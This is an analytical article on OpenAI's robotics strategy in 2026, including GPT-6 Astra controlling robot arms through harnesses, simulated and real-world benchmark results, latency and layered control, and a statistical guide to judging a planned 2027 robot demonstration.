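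Most of those hours would be repetitive, though. Levine gives the example of a welding robot in a car factory, which may make a million welds a month but produce data that is useful for little except welding cars. The fleet would provide more useful data than the teleoperators only if at least 3.4% of its hours were as useful as an hour of teleoperation. Robots in a thousand different homes would probably reach that share easily, but a thousand robots changing the same part in the same kind of server might not after the first few weeks. If only 1% of their hours were useful for training, that would be 58,000 hours a year.

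Levine expects structured workplaces to accept robots sooner than homes will, but he expects each hour of data collected there to be less useful. He even thinks a company that makes warehouse robots would benefit from collecting recordings of robots putting away cutlery. OpenAI plans to start with infrastructure, so it faces an awkward choice between deploying robots sooner and collecting more useful data.

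The fleet also can't pay for itself until the robots work without much supervision. If each person could look after only ten robots, OpenAI would need 100 people on duty at any time. Covering 16 hours every day would take nearly 300 employees, three times the staff of the teleoperation laboratory.

A company can also learn from robots it doesn't own. In October 2026, with *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who upload recordings from their own robots and get back a model adapted to those robots. It also works closely with companies already deploying robots, so it can see how its models perform on many machines and jobs without buying the machines.

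The most valuable data OpenAI could get from a fleet of its own robots would be records of failures on its own hardware, with the forces and joint readings that led to them, in places where the robot will have to work. The other sources lack this data. That is a good reason for OpenAI to build robots eventually, but the fleet's data won't help much with the demonstration in 2027. Ten prototypes running 16 hours a day would record 58,400 hours in a year, less than a third of what the 100 teleoperators could produce.

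## Using a general-purpose model as the brain

OpenAI now hopes to need far less robot data, because GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm without robot-specific training. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and presented it in the release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, as a model for computer use, software, science and professional work. The following week Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI robotics employee, connected it to a cheap arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026) described the results after five attempts as "astonishingly good" in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

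Language models have helped to run robots since 2022, when Google's SayCan used one to break jobs, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps. Other software then had to control the robot as it carried out each step, such as fetching a rag. In 2023 Google trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, and the resulting model, RT-2, produced gripper positions itself. Astra also produces gripper positions itself, but without being trained on the demonstrations.

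### From a picture to a movement

A model needs a harness, the software that connects it to the robot. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one for two simulated arms. Before each decision, Astra receives an image from the head camera and one from each wrist, plus the current positions of the joints and grippers. It returns a target for either gripper: a point in space, an orientation and how wide to open. A conventional planning program works out a path for the joints, and the arm follows it for at most 0.8 seconds. Astra then receives new images and how far the gripper still is from the target, and chooses again.

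The planner relies on inverse kinematics, the geometry that turns a gripper position into joint angles. For a simple arm that moves in a plane, the angle E inside the elbow is given by cos E = (a² + b² − d²) / 2ab, where a and b are the lengths of the upper arm and forearm and d is the distance from the shoulder to the target. If both parts are 30 cm long and the target is 50 cm away, E is about 113 degrees. Real arms have more joints and longer equations, but solving them doesn't require robot data. A model that can judge where a cup is can therefore reach for it without having learned anything about motors.

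The planner occasionally produced a wild swing, and without the 0.8-second limit the arm would finish it before Astra received another image. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, this limit and a full record of earlier images raised Astra's score from 29.7 to 38.0 out of 100. After further changes, including estimates of depth and code for calculating 3D positions, the score reached 50.3. In a set of 42 attempts, depth images alone cut the number of times a gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16. Wang and colleagues used the same model throughout, so much of its early weakness came from the harness.

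A model can also control a robot by writing short programs. *HexaShell* (2026) reprints one for pressing numbered buttons. The model picked out each button in the camera image and called a function that converts a point in the image to a position in space. It moved the closed gripper above a button, lowered it in a straight line with a contact option switched on, raised it and took a new picture. The job took five short blocks of code. Each block runs at the robot's speed, so the arm doesn't have to wait for the model mid-press.

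Nvidia's ASPIRE goes further and has the model debug its own programs after a failure, then save the ones that work. With Astra, it succeeded on 99% of attempts across 80 tasks in one simulated benchmark and on every attempt in two smaller ones, according to iFeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) ("Nvidia open-sources a robot harness, and with GPT-6 Astra it tops every benchmark overnight"). *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that ASPIRE practised on the same tasks before these scores were recorded.

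### The Astranomy study

The result most often cited in support of OpenAI's new approach comes from *Astranomy*, which Yang, Khetan and Zhang of Nvidia Research published on 14 October 2026. They tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks. In each task, a robot arm follows a written instruction to select, rearrange, stack or reorient objects, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). The table also includes later results from Apple, where Bagherieh and colleagues built a harness called AMP1, and results for the best robot-specific policies on Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard.

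| Setup | Training for robots? | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon with AMP1 | No | 85.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with AMP1 | No | 82.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best agent setup in *Astranomy* | No | 74.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, generating actions directly in *Astranomy* | No | 66.3% |
| Lakeside, best robot-specific policy | Yes | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5, best vision-language-action model | Yes | 49.2% |

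Song explains that the two *Astranomy* results differ because the better setup ran Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which kept the context of the whole attempt. The other setup's success rate was 8.5 percentage points lower but still well above Lakeside's.

The harness affects the results so much that readers can't use the table to rank the models. *Astranomy* also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 30 of the tasks and reported a success rate of 25.3%. With Apple's harness, the same model reached 82.8% on all 120. Still, Google's and Anthropic's models can clearly do these tasks too when they run on Apple's software. OpenAI may build a good robot brain out of Astra, but other companies will be able to build one as well.

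A large model's main weakness is that it's slow, and simulation leaves this out. In Bagherieh and colleagues' simulated tests, the clock stopped while the model was reasoning, so a slow answer carried no penalty. The depth readings were also free of noise. Outside a simulator, a cup keeps rolling while the model works out where it is. Surfaces also reflect, cables snag and grippers wear.

Simulated tests can also understate a robot's ability. AMP1 failed 173 of 1,200 attempts with Gemini 4 Argon, but Bagherieh and colleagues traced 121 of those failures to the benchmark. Some objects were too wide or heavy for the gripper, and in other cases the automatic checker rejected a correct result.

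### Tests on real robots

The day after Astra's release, Menon, Machcha and colleagues published a report for the robot-testing project RoboCurve. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) ("The OpenAI of robotics turns out to be OpenAI itself?"). The puzzle piece is harder because it has to line up closely with the recess and slide in without jamming, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate for the puzzle piece could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

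Astra does much better at a similar task in simulation. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), it inserted a peg in 92% of attempts, compared with 98% for people. The tasks differ, so simulation may not explain the whole gap between Astra's simulated and real results, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a successful insertion in simulation as proof that Astra can do it with a real robot.

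The best results on a real arm come from Apple. Bagherieh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 control of a Franka arm, the make that OpenAI's data laboratory uses, with a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. It had no demonstrations and no ready-made skills for grasping or pushing. They compared it with two robot-specific policies, FLUX 3 Action and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on twelve tasks with nine trials each:

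- Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, or 96.3%.
- FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 49, or 45.4%.
- π0.5 succeeded in 30, or 27.8%.

The comparison slightly favours Opus 5.5 because it could restart the arm after a collision, while a controller error ended the trial for the other two. Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 94 trials without restarts.

In one trial the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on top of a bin and was too wide to grasp. Opus 5.5 had the arm slide the plate up against the bin, then push the bowl off the edge and onto the plate. The specialised policies often kept trying an impossible grasp until time ran out. But none of the twelve tasks needed a tight fit, so this test doesn't contradict the puzzle result.

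The successful trials took an average of 280 seconds, of which the arm spent 69 moving and 211 waiting for the model. A parts-loading station at BMW has a cycle of 37 seconds, according to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) ("Astra's shock wave and 50 days in the robot industry"), though the jobs are different, so the comparison is only rough. Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year. If the waiting time fell as fast, which is far from certain, the average would be about 90 seconds after one year and 71 after two. Nearly all of those 71 seconds would be arm movement, and the total would still be almost twice BMW's cycle.

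Cost is a problem too. Huxiu mentions a test in which putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. Wang and colleagues' best setup cost at least $12.53 per attempt and succeeded 43.3% of the time, so each success cost at least about $29.

Practice helps with both, at least in simulation. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 keep a folder of notes and code while it practised each RoboDojo task up to 48 times, without changing the model itself. Its success rate rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. After two rounds of practice, the system needed half as many calls to the model because it could reuse code from earlier attempts. This approach suits a robot that does the same repair every day, as in a data center, better than one that gets a new request every few minutes.

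### Why a second is too long

A robot walking at 1 metre a second covers a metre while a large model takes one second to answer. Huxiu reports that a single answer from Astra took 18.56 seconds. The robot would cover almost 19 metres in that time.

A robot has even less time to correct its balance. Suppose a standing robot's centre of mass is 1 metre above its ankles, it leans forward by 1 degree, and its ankles go limp. It then topples like a pole, and the lean grows as θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h)), where θ₀ is the starting angle, g is 9.8 m/s² and h is the height of the centre of mass. The lean hardly changes in the first hundredth of a second, but after one second it is more than 11 degrees, which puts the centre of mass 20 cm ahead of the ankles and probably beyond the toes. A controller that corrects the ankles 500 times a second can stop the fall while the lean is still about 1 degree.

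Tasks that need precise contact have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a gripper pushes a part into a slot at 5 cm a second and the part jams, a model with a one-second delay will command another 5 cm of travel before it can respond. A controller that reads the force 500 times a second can react within a tenth of a millimetre of travel.

Huxiu describes an attempt in which Astra controlled a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, without a fast controller. The attempt lasted five seconds.

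### Splitting the control into layers

Engineers deal with the delay by giving the slow model only decisions that don't need to be made quickly. The figures below are typical speeds from several robots rather than from one design.

| Layer | How often it acts | Its job | Training for the particular robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose model | Every 1 to 20 seconds | Work out the task, then choose a target or write code | None in the tests above |
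| Planner or learned policy | About 30 to 200 times a second | Turn the target into a path for the limbs | None for simple reaching, a lot for fingers and difficult contact |
| Balance and joint control | Up to 1,000 times a second | Set the motors and keep the robot upright | Little for a fixed arm, a lot for a two-legged humanoid |

In the *VICTR* (2026) pilot study, Astra wrote part of the middle layer itself. Before the task started, it wrote a program that sent gripper targets to the robot 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. During the task, Astra supplied one to three seconds of movement at a time, and the program carried it out.

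A humanoid needs more than such a program. An arm on a table can hold still for 20 seconds while it waits for an answer, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing. The Chinese robot maker Galbot tested Astra on 30 simulated humanoid tasks and found that it beat the baseline methods on 13. Astra relied on whole-body controllers that had already been trained, so "no robot-specific training" is true only of the top layer (Galbot Team, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*).

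Hands need special training as well. When Astra directly controlled a robot hand to turn objects in its grasp, it had difficulty coordinating the contacts between the fingers. With the help of a learned policy, it succeeded in five of ten trials in which it also used earlier experience.

Astra can also leave the movement to a robot-specific policy and only check each action that the policy proposes. In one test, according to Huxiu, this raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without any new data or retraining, though that rate is still low.

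A general-purpose model can also write a robot's controller. In Nvidia's ENPIRE project, coding agents running on models such as GPT-5.5 wrote control code, tested it on real arms and kept whatever worked. The resulting controllers reached 99% on some precise tasks by the project's own measure, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. Bagherieh and colleagues similarly suggest training small, fast models on recordings of large ones controlling robots. OpenAI's Sora plan ended with much the same step, so the reorganisation may have changed which large model is used to train the small one more than it changed the need for a small one.

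OpenAI also seems to be planning a layered system, which Xiaobo infers from its job adverts for firmware and control engineers. A humanoid would probably also need a small model on board in case the internet connection fails, since Astra is far too large to run on a robot.

### Is robotics still a special problem?

Guanya Shi interpreted OpenAI's decision as a sign that the company sees robotics as "no longer a special problem", but didn't necessarily endorse the decision. OpenAI's explanation to Shao seems to confirm Shi's interpretation.

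Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said that a GPT model with no extra training had controlled a robot that found the right paint on a palette, changed colours and cleaned its brush. He predicted that GPT-7 might solve the whole field's problems in 2027, according to Huxiu. Unitree is strongest in robot bodies, so it would benefit if anyone could buy a good brain. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could well do both the reasoning and the movement.

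Physical Intelligence made the opposing case before Astra existed. It argued that explaining how to play the violin doesn't make anyone a violinist, because the student has to practise. It added that a robot can't follow an instruction such as "pick up the knife" until it has learned that basic skill. The second point no longer holds, since Opus 5.5 worked out grasping for itself in Apple's tests. The first has held up better, since two successes out of 20 on the puzzle strongly suggest that understanding the instructions isn't enough without practice.

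Other robot specialists mainly doubt Astra's control of movement. *VICTR*, a paper about adapting specialised models to new tasks, calls Astra a capable planner but finds that robot-specific policies are still better at physical execution. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow and doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said, "Currently it's not very useful," but added that its abilities had shocked people.

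The disagreement is largely about whether speed and touch will improve along with general intelligence. Speed probably will improve. RT-2's largest version produced only one to three commands a second in 2023, while π0.7 produces 50 positions a second by planning them in batches. It's less clear that a model trained on text and images will get much better at handling forces, which appear in neither. Shi's reading of OpenAI's view fits tasks like sorting and tidying well, but so far it doesn't fit assembly or work with humanlike fingers.

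### Is the brain harder than the body?

Apple's test is good evidence for Altman's claim that the brain is harder than the body, though the claim also suits OpenAI because it sells AI models. Bagherieh and colleagues used the same kind of arm, gripper and cameras throughout, and changing the brain raised the success rate from 28% to 96%. In simulation, replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 raised it from 35.2% to 82.8%. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had expected key insertion and peanut-butter spreading to require force sensors. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with cameras and simple grippers.

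But all of this evidence comes from arms with simple grippers, which are the easy part of the body. We can infer little from it about hands, which Tesla has been stuck on for more than a year.

The word "brain" also covers both deciding what to do and controlling movement. General-purpose models have made deciding much easier within a few months. The remaining difficulty is mostly control at the moment of contact, which depends on touch sensors and on joints that yield at the right time. Xiaobo expects touch, actuators, low-level control and real-world data to become more valuable as general models improve. If that's right, the hardest part of the brain will be the one most difficult to separate from the body.

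How well the claim holds up also depends on OpenAI's goal. For a demonstration, the brain is probably not the main limit. A company can choose the task and rehearse it, so Optimus could practise kung fu and Atlas could do a spinning jump even though neither could do a day's housework. A general-purpose model would even let a robot respond to unrehearsed requests, if the audience could tolerate the pauses. OpenAI more immediately needs a working body and a fast controller to keep it upright.

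For useful work, Altman is mostly right. A robot that takes 280 seconds per task would finish about 100 tasks in an eight-hour shift and, at Apple's failure rate, get about four wrong. That might be acceptable for tidying a storeroom overnight but not on a production line, and better motors wouldn't help much. The body still matters for work that needs fingers and for jobs long enough to wear out the hands.

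For production, the claim is wrong, or at least unproven. OpenAI can copy a finished model at almost no cost, but every extra robot needs its own actuators and durable hands. The brain's computing cost also grows with the number of robots. In 50 simulated attempts at RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot Team used 1.132 billion tokens (the units of text and images that a model processes) with Astra in direct control, or about 23 million per attempt. When a robot-specific policy did part of the work, the team used about 12 million per attempt. A large fleet would therefore give OpenAI a strong financial reason to move as much of the brain as possible into small models on the robots.

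## How to judge the demonstration planned for 2027

A company that chooses its own task, room and camera angle can make almost any robot look capable. Altman has promised only a "cool demo", so OpenAI can choose all three. Seven questions help a viewer judge what the robot can really do. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question changes what the later answers mean. For example, if a person was steering the robot, a perfect score over a hundred attempts mostly measures that person's skill.

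| Question | A good answer | Signs of a weak answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is controlling the robot? | OpenAI states which movements its software chose and what any person did | "AI-powered", or no statement |
| Did anyone cut the video or speed it up? | One continuous shot at normal speed, with a clock in view | The camera angle changes in the middle of a task |
| How many attempts were there? | A count of every attempt, judged by a rule set beforehand | One perfect run |
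| Were the place and objects new to the robot? | Rooms and objects that were not in its training data | OpenAI's own laboratory or a film set |
| How long did it run? | Hours on one robot, including battery changes | A few minutes, or a total shared by several robots |
| How often did people step in? | Every intervention, including remote help and resets | "Zero failures", with no definition of failure |
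| Who chose the task? | Outsiders, on the day | A request that happens to suit the objects on the table |

### Who is controlling the robot?

The NESS (2025), a sceptics' site, explains that a robot can perform a task autonomously, follow a pre-programmed sequence or be operated by a person. One demonstration can combine all three.

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, Optimus robots mingled with guests and served drinks. Employees elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' interactions, including conversations, but the robots walked without outside control, according to TelecomLive's *Tesla's optimus bots remotely operated by humans at recent cybercab event*. Tesla had not advertised this help, though at least one robot said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous," according to Fortune (2025). Six days after the event, Tesla engineer Milan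 Kovac confirmed that people had assisted the robots "to some extent", according to Benzinga's *Tesla Engineer Admits Optimus Robots Were 'Human Assisted To Some Extent'*. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reported that Tesla responded to the controversy by posting a video of the robot's abilities.

Viewers should ask separately whether software or a person controls the robot's legs, hands and voice. The walking at Tesla's event was evidence of progress, but a guest who chatted with a robot and took a drink from it could easily have credited the software with a person's work.

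1X was much more open about its home robot, NEO. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested it in October 2025 and told readers that an operator in a VR headset was controlling it. Even with this help, NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher, according to the extract in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025). These results show how well the body works under human control, and software would probably have done worse.

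NEO still needed human help in February 2026, according to Merritt (2026) in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. By July, 1X had shown new hands with touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) pointed out in *Home robots can already walk* that better hands would still need reliable autonomy. In late October, a year after Stern's test, the Russian magazine Computerra (2026) reported that NEO was on sale but working under an operator in a VR headset.

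A viewer can often detect a script when someone moves an object after the robot has started reaching for it. A robot following a fixed sequence will close its hand where the object used to be. A robot that adjusts could still be teleoperated, since an operator would also see the object move, so there is no good substitute for a clear statement from the company about whether a person was controlling it.

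Many companies don't say whether the robot in a video is autonomous. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Token Runner checked ten videos from robot makers on 28 October. Three, all from Figure, carried a statement that the robot was autonomous. One had partial labels, five had none, and Token Runner couldn't check the last. A missing label doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot, but a company that has achieved autonomy has a strong reason to say so. Where there is a label, it is only the company's own claim.

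### Cuts, speed and retakes

Payne, summarising an article on video ethics for the robotics site Robohub, asks researchers to disclose teleoperation, scripting, sped-up footage and tethers. A tether may hold the robot up, power it or give it a faster connection to a computer. A cable or overhead harness just outside the frame could hide a humanoid's weak battery or poor balance.

Viewers can check the speed of a video by timing a falling object. Something that drops off a table 75 cm high takes about 0.39 seconds to reach the floor, or about 12 frames at 30 frames a second. If it lands in six frames, the video is running at double speed.

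Cuts in a video of the demonstration would matter more than usual because of how OpenAI hopes to control the robot. In Apple's tests with Claude Opus 5.5, the arm spent about three quarters of the average successful trial waiting for the model. An editor could cut the waiting and keep every movement, and the robot would look about four times as fast.

The video that Figure made with OpenAI's model in March 2024 does well on most of this. Brett Adcock confirmed that it ran at actual speed and that nobody teleoperated the robot, according to New Atlas. OpenAI's model handled the images and speech, while Figure's own networks turned the results into movement. So the video was good evidence that OpenAI's model could understand a scene and talk about it, but the dexterity came from Figure, and in 2027 OpenAI will have to supply that too.

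In his assurances, Adcock did not say how many attempts the robot had made. TechRadar's *Forget Sora, this is the AI video that will blow your mind* noted that the recording could have been the robot's hundredth run through the routine. OpenAI's Dactyl video matched the best of ten trials, but the researchers published all ten results.

### What a few successes can prove

Suppose a robot fails a fraction p of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds 20 times in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. If p is 14%, that chance is about 5%. A run of 20 successes therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 14% at 95% confidence, but a robot that fails one time in ten could easily produce such a run. The same calculation for other numbers of attempts gives these limits:

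| Attempts, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single perfect video belongs in the top row of the table. If the company recorded several takes and published the best, even the limit in that row is too generous to the robot.

The true success rate is also uncertain when a robot fails a few times. If it succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its true rate is between about 68% and 99%. NVIDIA calculates that with 1,030 attempts and almost the same observed rate, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. It adds that most published benchmarks include too few attempts to show which of two policies is better.

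Long tasks are harder because each step adds a chance of failure. If a robot must complete ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, it completes all ten in about 60% of its attempts (0.95¹⁰). To finish the whole task 95% of the time, it must succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

Retakes can hide a very low success rate. If the robot had an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, it would complete all ten only 11% of the time. But if OpenAI filmed 20 takes, it would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one perfect run.

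A robot that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish a task. If it detects each failure and can retry that step once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate over ten steps rises from 60% to about 97.5%. This assumes that the mistake can be undone, as it can when a sock misses the basket but not when a glass breaks. A demonstration in which the robot makes a mistake and corrects it would therefore be more encouraging than a flawless one.

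Partial success can also look better than it is. *X2Real* (2026) reports that in simulated tests, a policy called DreamZero finished under 5% of tasks in familiar conditions but scored 34 out of 100 for progress towards finishing them. Short clips of a policy like that would show plenty of competent reaching and grasping, so viewers need to see the task completed.

### New rooms and new objects

These calculations apply only to the conditions of the test, so twenty successes in one kitchen are evidence only about that kitchen. The best-practice guide *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) treats test conditions as part of the result. In *X2Real*, another policy's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when the simulated conditions differed from those in training.

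Robot policies usually cope better with new lighting and background textures than with a new camera position or different starting positions for the robot and objects, according to the research that *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reviews. Repainting the kitchen would therefore probably be an easy test, even if it looked tough. A better test would be to start the robot half a metre to the left and put the cups on a different shelf, though this would be less impressive to watch.

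OpenAI should also state what it means by "new". A robot might never have seen a particular mug but have handled thousands of similar ones. Success with that mug would still be useful, because most mugs in homes are ordinary, but it would be weaker evidence than success with a kind of object or chore that was missing from the robot's training.

### A long run, and help along the way

Figure gave the best recent example of a long demonstration in May 2026. Scott Walter, a robotics veteran, had publicly argued that humanoids would be of limited use until they could match human speed and work an eight-hour shift without intervention. Adcock promised a livestream for the next day, and it began on 13 May, according to Glitchwire. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reported that three F.03 robots took turns sorting packages.

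The robots kept working past the eight-hour target. They had sorted more than 30,000 packages after a day, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, and about 50,000 after nearly 40 hours, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Live in the Future, a weaker source, puts the final total at about 250,000 in 200 hours. All three counts work out to roughly one package every 2.9 seconds, so the pace hardly changed. This is good evidence of the whole system's endurance, though each robot had breaks to cool down and recharge.

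In a separate ten-hour contest on 18 May, a Figure intern named Aime sorted 12,924 packages and the robot sorted 12,732, according to figures ProPakistani (2026) took from Adcock. The robot was 1.5% slower, but it could have continued into the next shift.

Adcock's claim of "zero failures" seems to have meant that the line kept running without human help, which is a reasonable definition for a warehouse but not the one most viewers would assume. An outside expert quoted by Humanoid.guide noticed barcodes facing the wrong way and a dropped package. Adcock explained that the software triggers an automatic reset when a robot gets stuck, and that a faulty robot walks off to maintenance while another takes over. Live in the Future nevertheless wrote that anyone could have watched the robots stumble, reset or fail, and that "They didn't." It also reported Adcock's joke about the intern's forearm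 being "basically broken" as a real injury. OpenAI's demonstration will be retold in the same way, so the original recording will be worth finding.

TechRadar reported that some viewers suspected people were steering the robots. A livestream prevents editing and makes retakes obvious, but it can't rule out human control, because an operator can steer a robot live.

The amount of help also determines whether a robot saves any work. If each robot needs a remote operator for five minutes an hour, one person can cover 12 robots at most, and fewer in practice because some will need help at the same time. If an operator steers the robot throughout, as in Stern's test, every robot needs its own person. Updating the robot's instructions, as someone regularly did in Physical Intelligence's espresso run, also counts as help.

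Walter's challenge fixed the length and the speed, but Figure still picked the job. Sorting packages suited its robots because the same short movement repeats thousands of times. An unplanned request is a more revealing test of a robot run by a general-purpose model, provided there are too many possible requests to rehearse. If the table holds five objects and three containers, there are only 15 ways to ask for an object to go in a container, and OpenAI could rehearse them all. The demonstration would be more convincing if OpenAI let visitors bring their own objects, or drew tasks at random from a long list written by outsiders.

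### Independent tests of robots

Some research groups already test robot policies on real hardware under rules that the developers don't control. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven institutions. An evaluator runs two policies on the same task without knowing which is which and records which did better. Combining many such comparisons gives a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. The evaluators choose the tasks and surroundings, so a developer can't prepare for a fixed list. The project began with just over 600 attempts and had 10,783 by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

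*RoboChallenge* (2025) puts real robots online so that developers can test their policies remotely on a set of tabletop tasks called Table30, and it publishes the recordings of every test. RoboDojo, whose simulated tasks Astra has attempted, also has a real-world version with 18 tasks and ten attempts at each. Three people score every attempt without knowing which policy they are watching.

| Test on real robots | Date | Scores |
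| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboArena | July 2026 | A ranking from paired comparisons, with no overall success rate |
| RoboChallenge, Table30 | February 2026 | DM0 37.3%, π0.5 17.7%, π0 9% |
| RoboDojo, real-world tasks | July 2026 | π0.5 12.8%, π0 1.7%, DM0 0%; human teleoperators 100% |

The Table30 scores come from Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, which DM0 leads. But DM0 failed all 180 of its attempts on RoboDojo, where the organisers trained each policy themselves on a fairly small set of examples. A single leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to which policy is best. Human operators completed every RoboDojo task with the same arms, so the hardware did not cause the policies' failures.

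These scores all predate Astra's release in September 2026 and are probably too low a standard for 2027. π0.5 was also far behind Claude Opus 5.5 in Apple's tests on a real arm. A viewer should compare OpenAI's robot with whatever tops the leaderboards on the day of the demonstration.

People also try to game popular leaderboards. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often didn't complete the comparisons assigned to them. RoboArena now marks entries with few results.

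None of the three evaluates a whole humanoid. They use robot arms at a table, mainly because testing robots in homes is slow and expensive. About 60 teams entered Meta's HomeRobot competition for household robots in simulation, but the organisers tried only three entries in a real apartment. Races test the rest of the body but don't require a robot to use its hands. In April 2026, a humanoid ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record.

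OpenAI could still have outsiders test the AI model that controls its robot before the body is ready. It could enter the model in RoboArena, which uses Franka arms, the same make OpenAI uses in its data laboratory. A good RoboArena ranking would be stronger evidence about the model than any video OpenAI could make itself.

### Three possible demonstrations

**A scripted performance.** OpenAI might show its humanoid dancing, or walking on stage and waving. This would prove that the body exists, that its actuators can deliver short bursts of power and that its fast controller can keep it upright. That would be real progress for a company that has not disclosed a prototype. But Tesla's Optimus was practising kung fu in October 2025, so OpenAI would be more than a year behind in this respect. Musk said those movements were "AI, not tele-operated", which may well be true, but a learned movement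 can be as fixed as a programmed one. A performance like this would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether Astra can run a robot.

**Autonomous work in a familiar room.** The robot might clear a table in a kitchen that OpenAI built for training. An uncut shot of it doing so with nobody steering would show that the general-purpose model, the fast controller and the hands work together. That is the hardest thing to infer from OpenAI's progress so far, because nearly all the evidence for general models comes from fixed arms with simple grippers. By May 2026 Figure had shown a robot doing a four-minute dishwasher task without human intervention, so OpenAI would be roughly a year behind. This kind of demonstration seems the most likely of the three, since it would look good on video and OpenAI could practise it for months. Eighteen successes out of 20 would be a respectable result, and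 publishing the two failures would make it more believable.

**Autonomous work in an unfamiliar room.** The most informative demonstration would send the robot into homes it had never entered, to do chores that the residents chose. One attempt in each of 20 homes would be better than 20 attempts in one home. The result to beat is Figure's 56% success rate at tidying living rooms in rented homes in September 2026. On a similar task, 18 successes out of 20 would clearly beat that rate, but 15 would not, because the true rate could then be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Eighteen successes would strongly support OpenAI's decision to rely on general-purpose models, and would put the company among the leaders within about a year of reorganising its robotics work. The demonstration would put little wear on the hands, because 20 chores with 50 grasps each come to 1,000 grasps, less than half of one busy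 shift.

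## Where the robots would work first

On at least three occasions in 2026, Altman has described where OpenAI's robots would work: in the hiring post of 31 May, on the Sources podcast in September and on another podcast in late October. He put infrastructure before homes in the first two, and talked only about infrastructure in October. Reporters have made the plan sound more detailed than it is.

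### What Altman said and what reporters added

The May post promised "robots to support skilled workers to build our future infrastructure" in the short term and a personal robot for everyone in the long term. It didn't define infrastructure, and "our" could mean OpenAI's or everybody's. eWeek reasonably concluded that the robots would go to job sites before homes. The website Tech Jack Solutions said the goal was to build data centers and power grids, but its only source was the same post.

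In September Altman added manufacturing to the work the robots would do before they entered homes. By 20 October Ginzburg had written that, "according to reports", the first robots would help to build facilities and run data centers. The claim that they would help run data centers seems to be based on little more than Altman's answer, "Both", when Alex Heath asked him about humanoids and data-center machines.

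Altman was more specific on 29 October on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. According to *Sam Altman*, a report by Constantin (2026) for the technology site The Next Web, Altman described AI-controlled robots that would run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build data centers. He called the result "self-replicating data centers" and said they were "within grasp". The data centers would run the AI that controls the robots, and the robots would make the parts and buildings for more data centers.

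The Next Web reported in a headline that OpenAI will use its robots to build data centers. Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026) ("OpenAI founder Altman on the Codex outage, the token-billing dispute and the multi-agent computing race"), a Chinese summary, also describes this as a plan, intended to get around supply bottlenecks. Altman's quoted words are less definite: "And so we'll try to make a lot of really cheap compute". Two weeks later, OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team.

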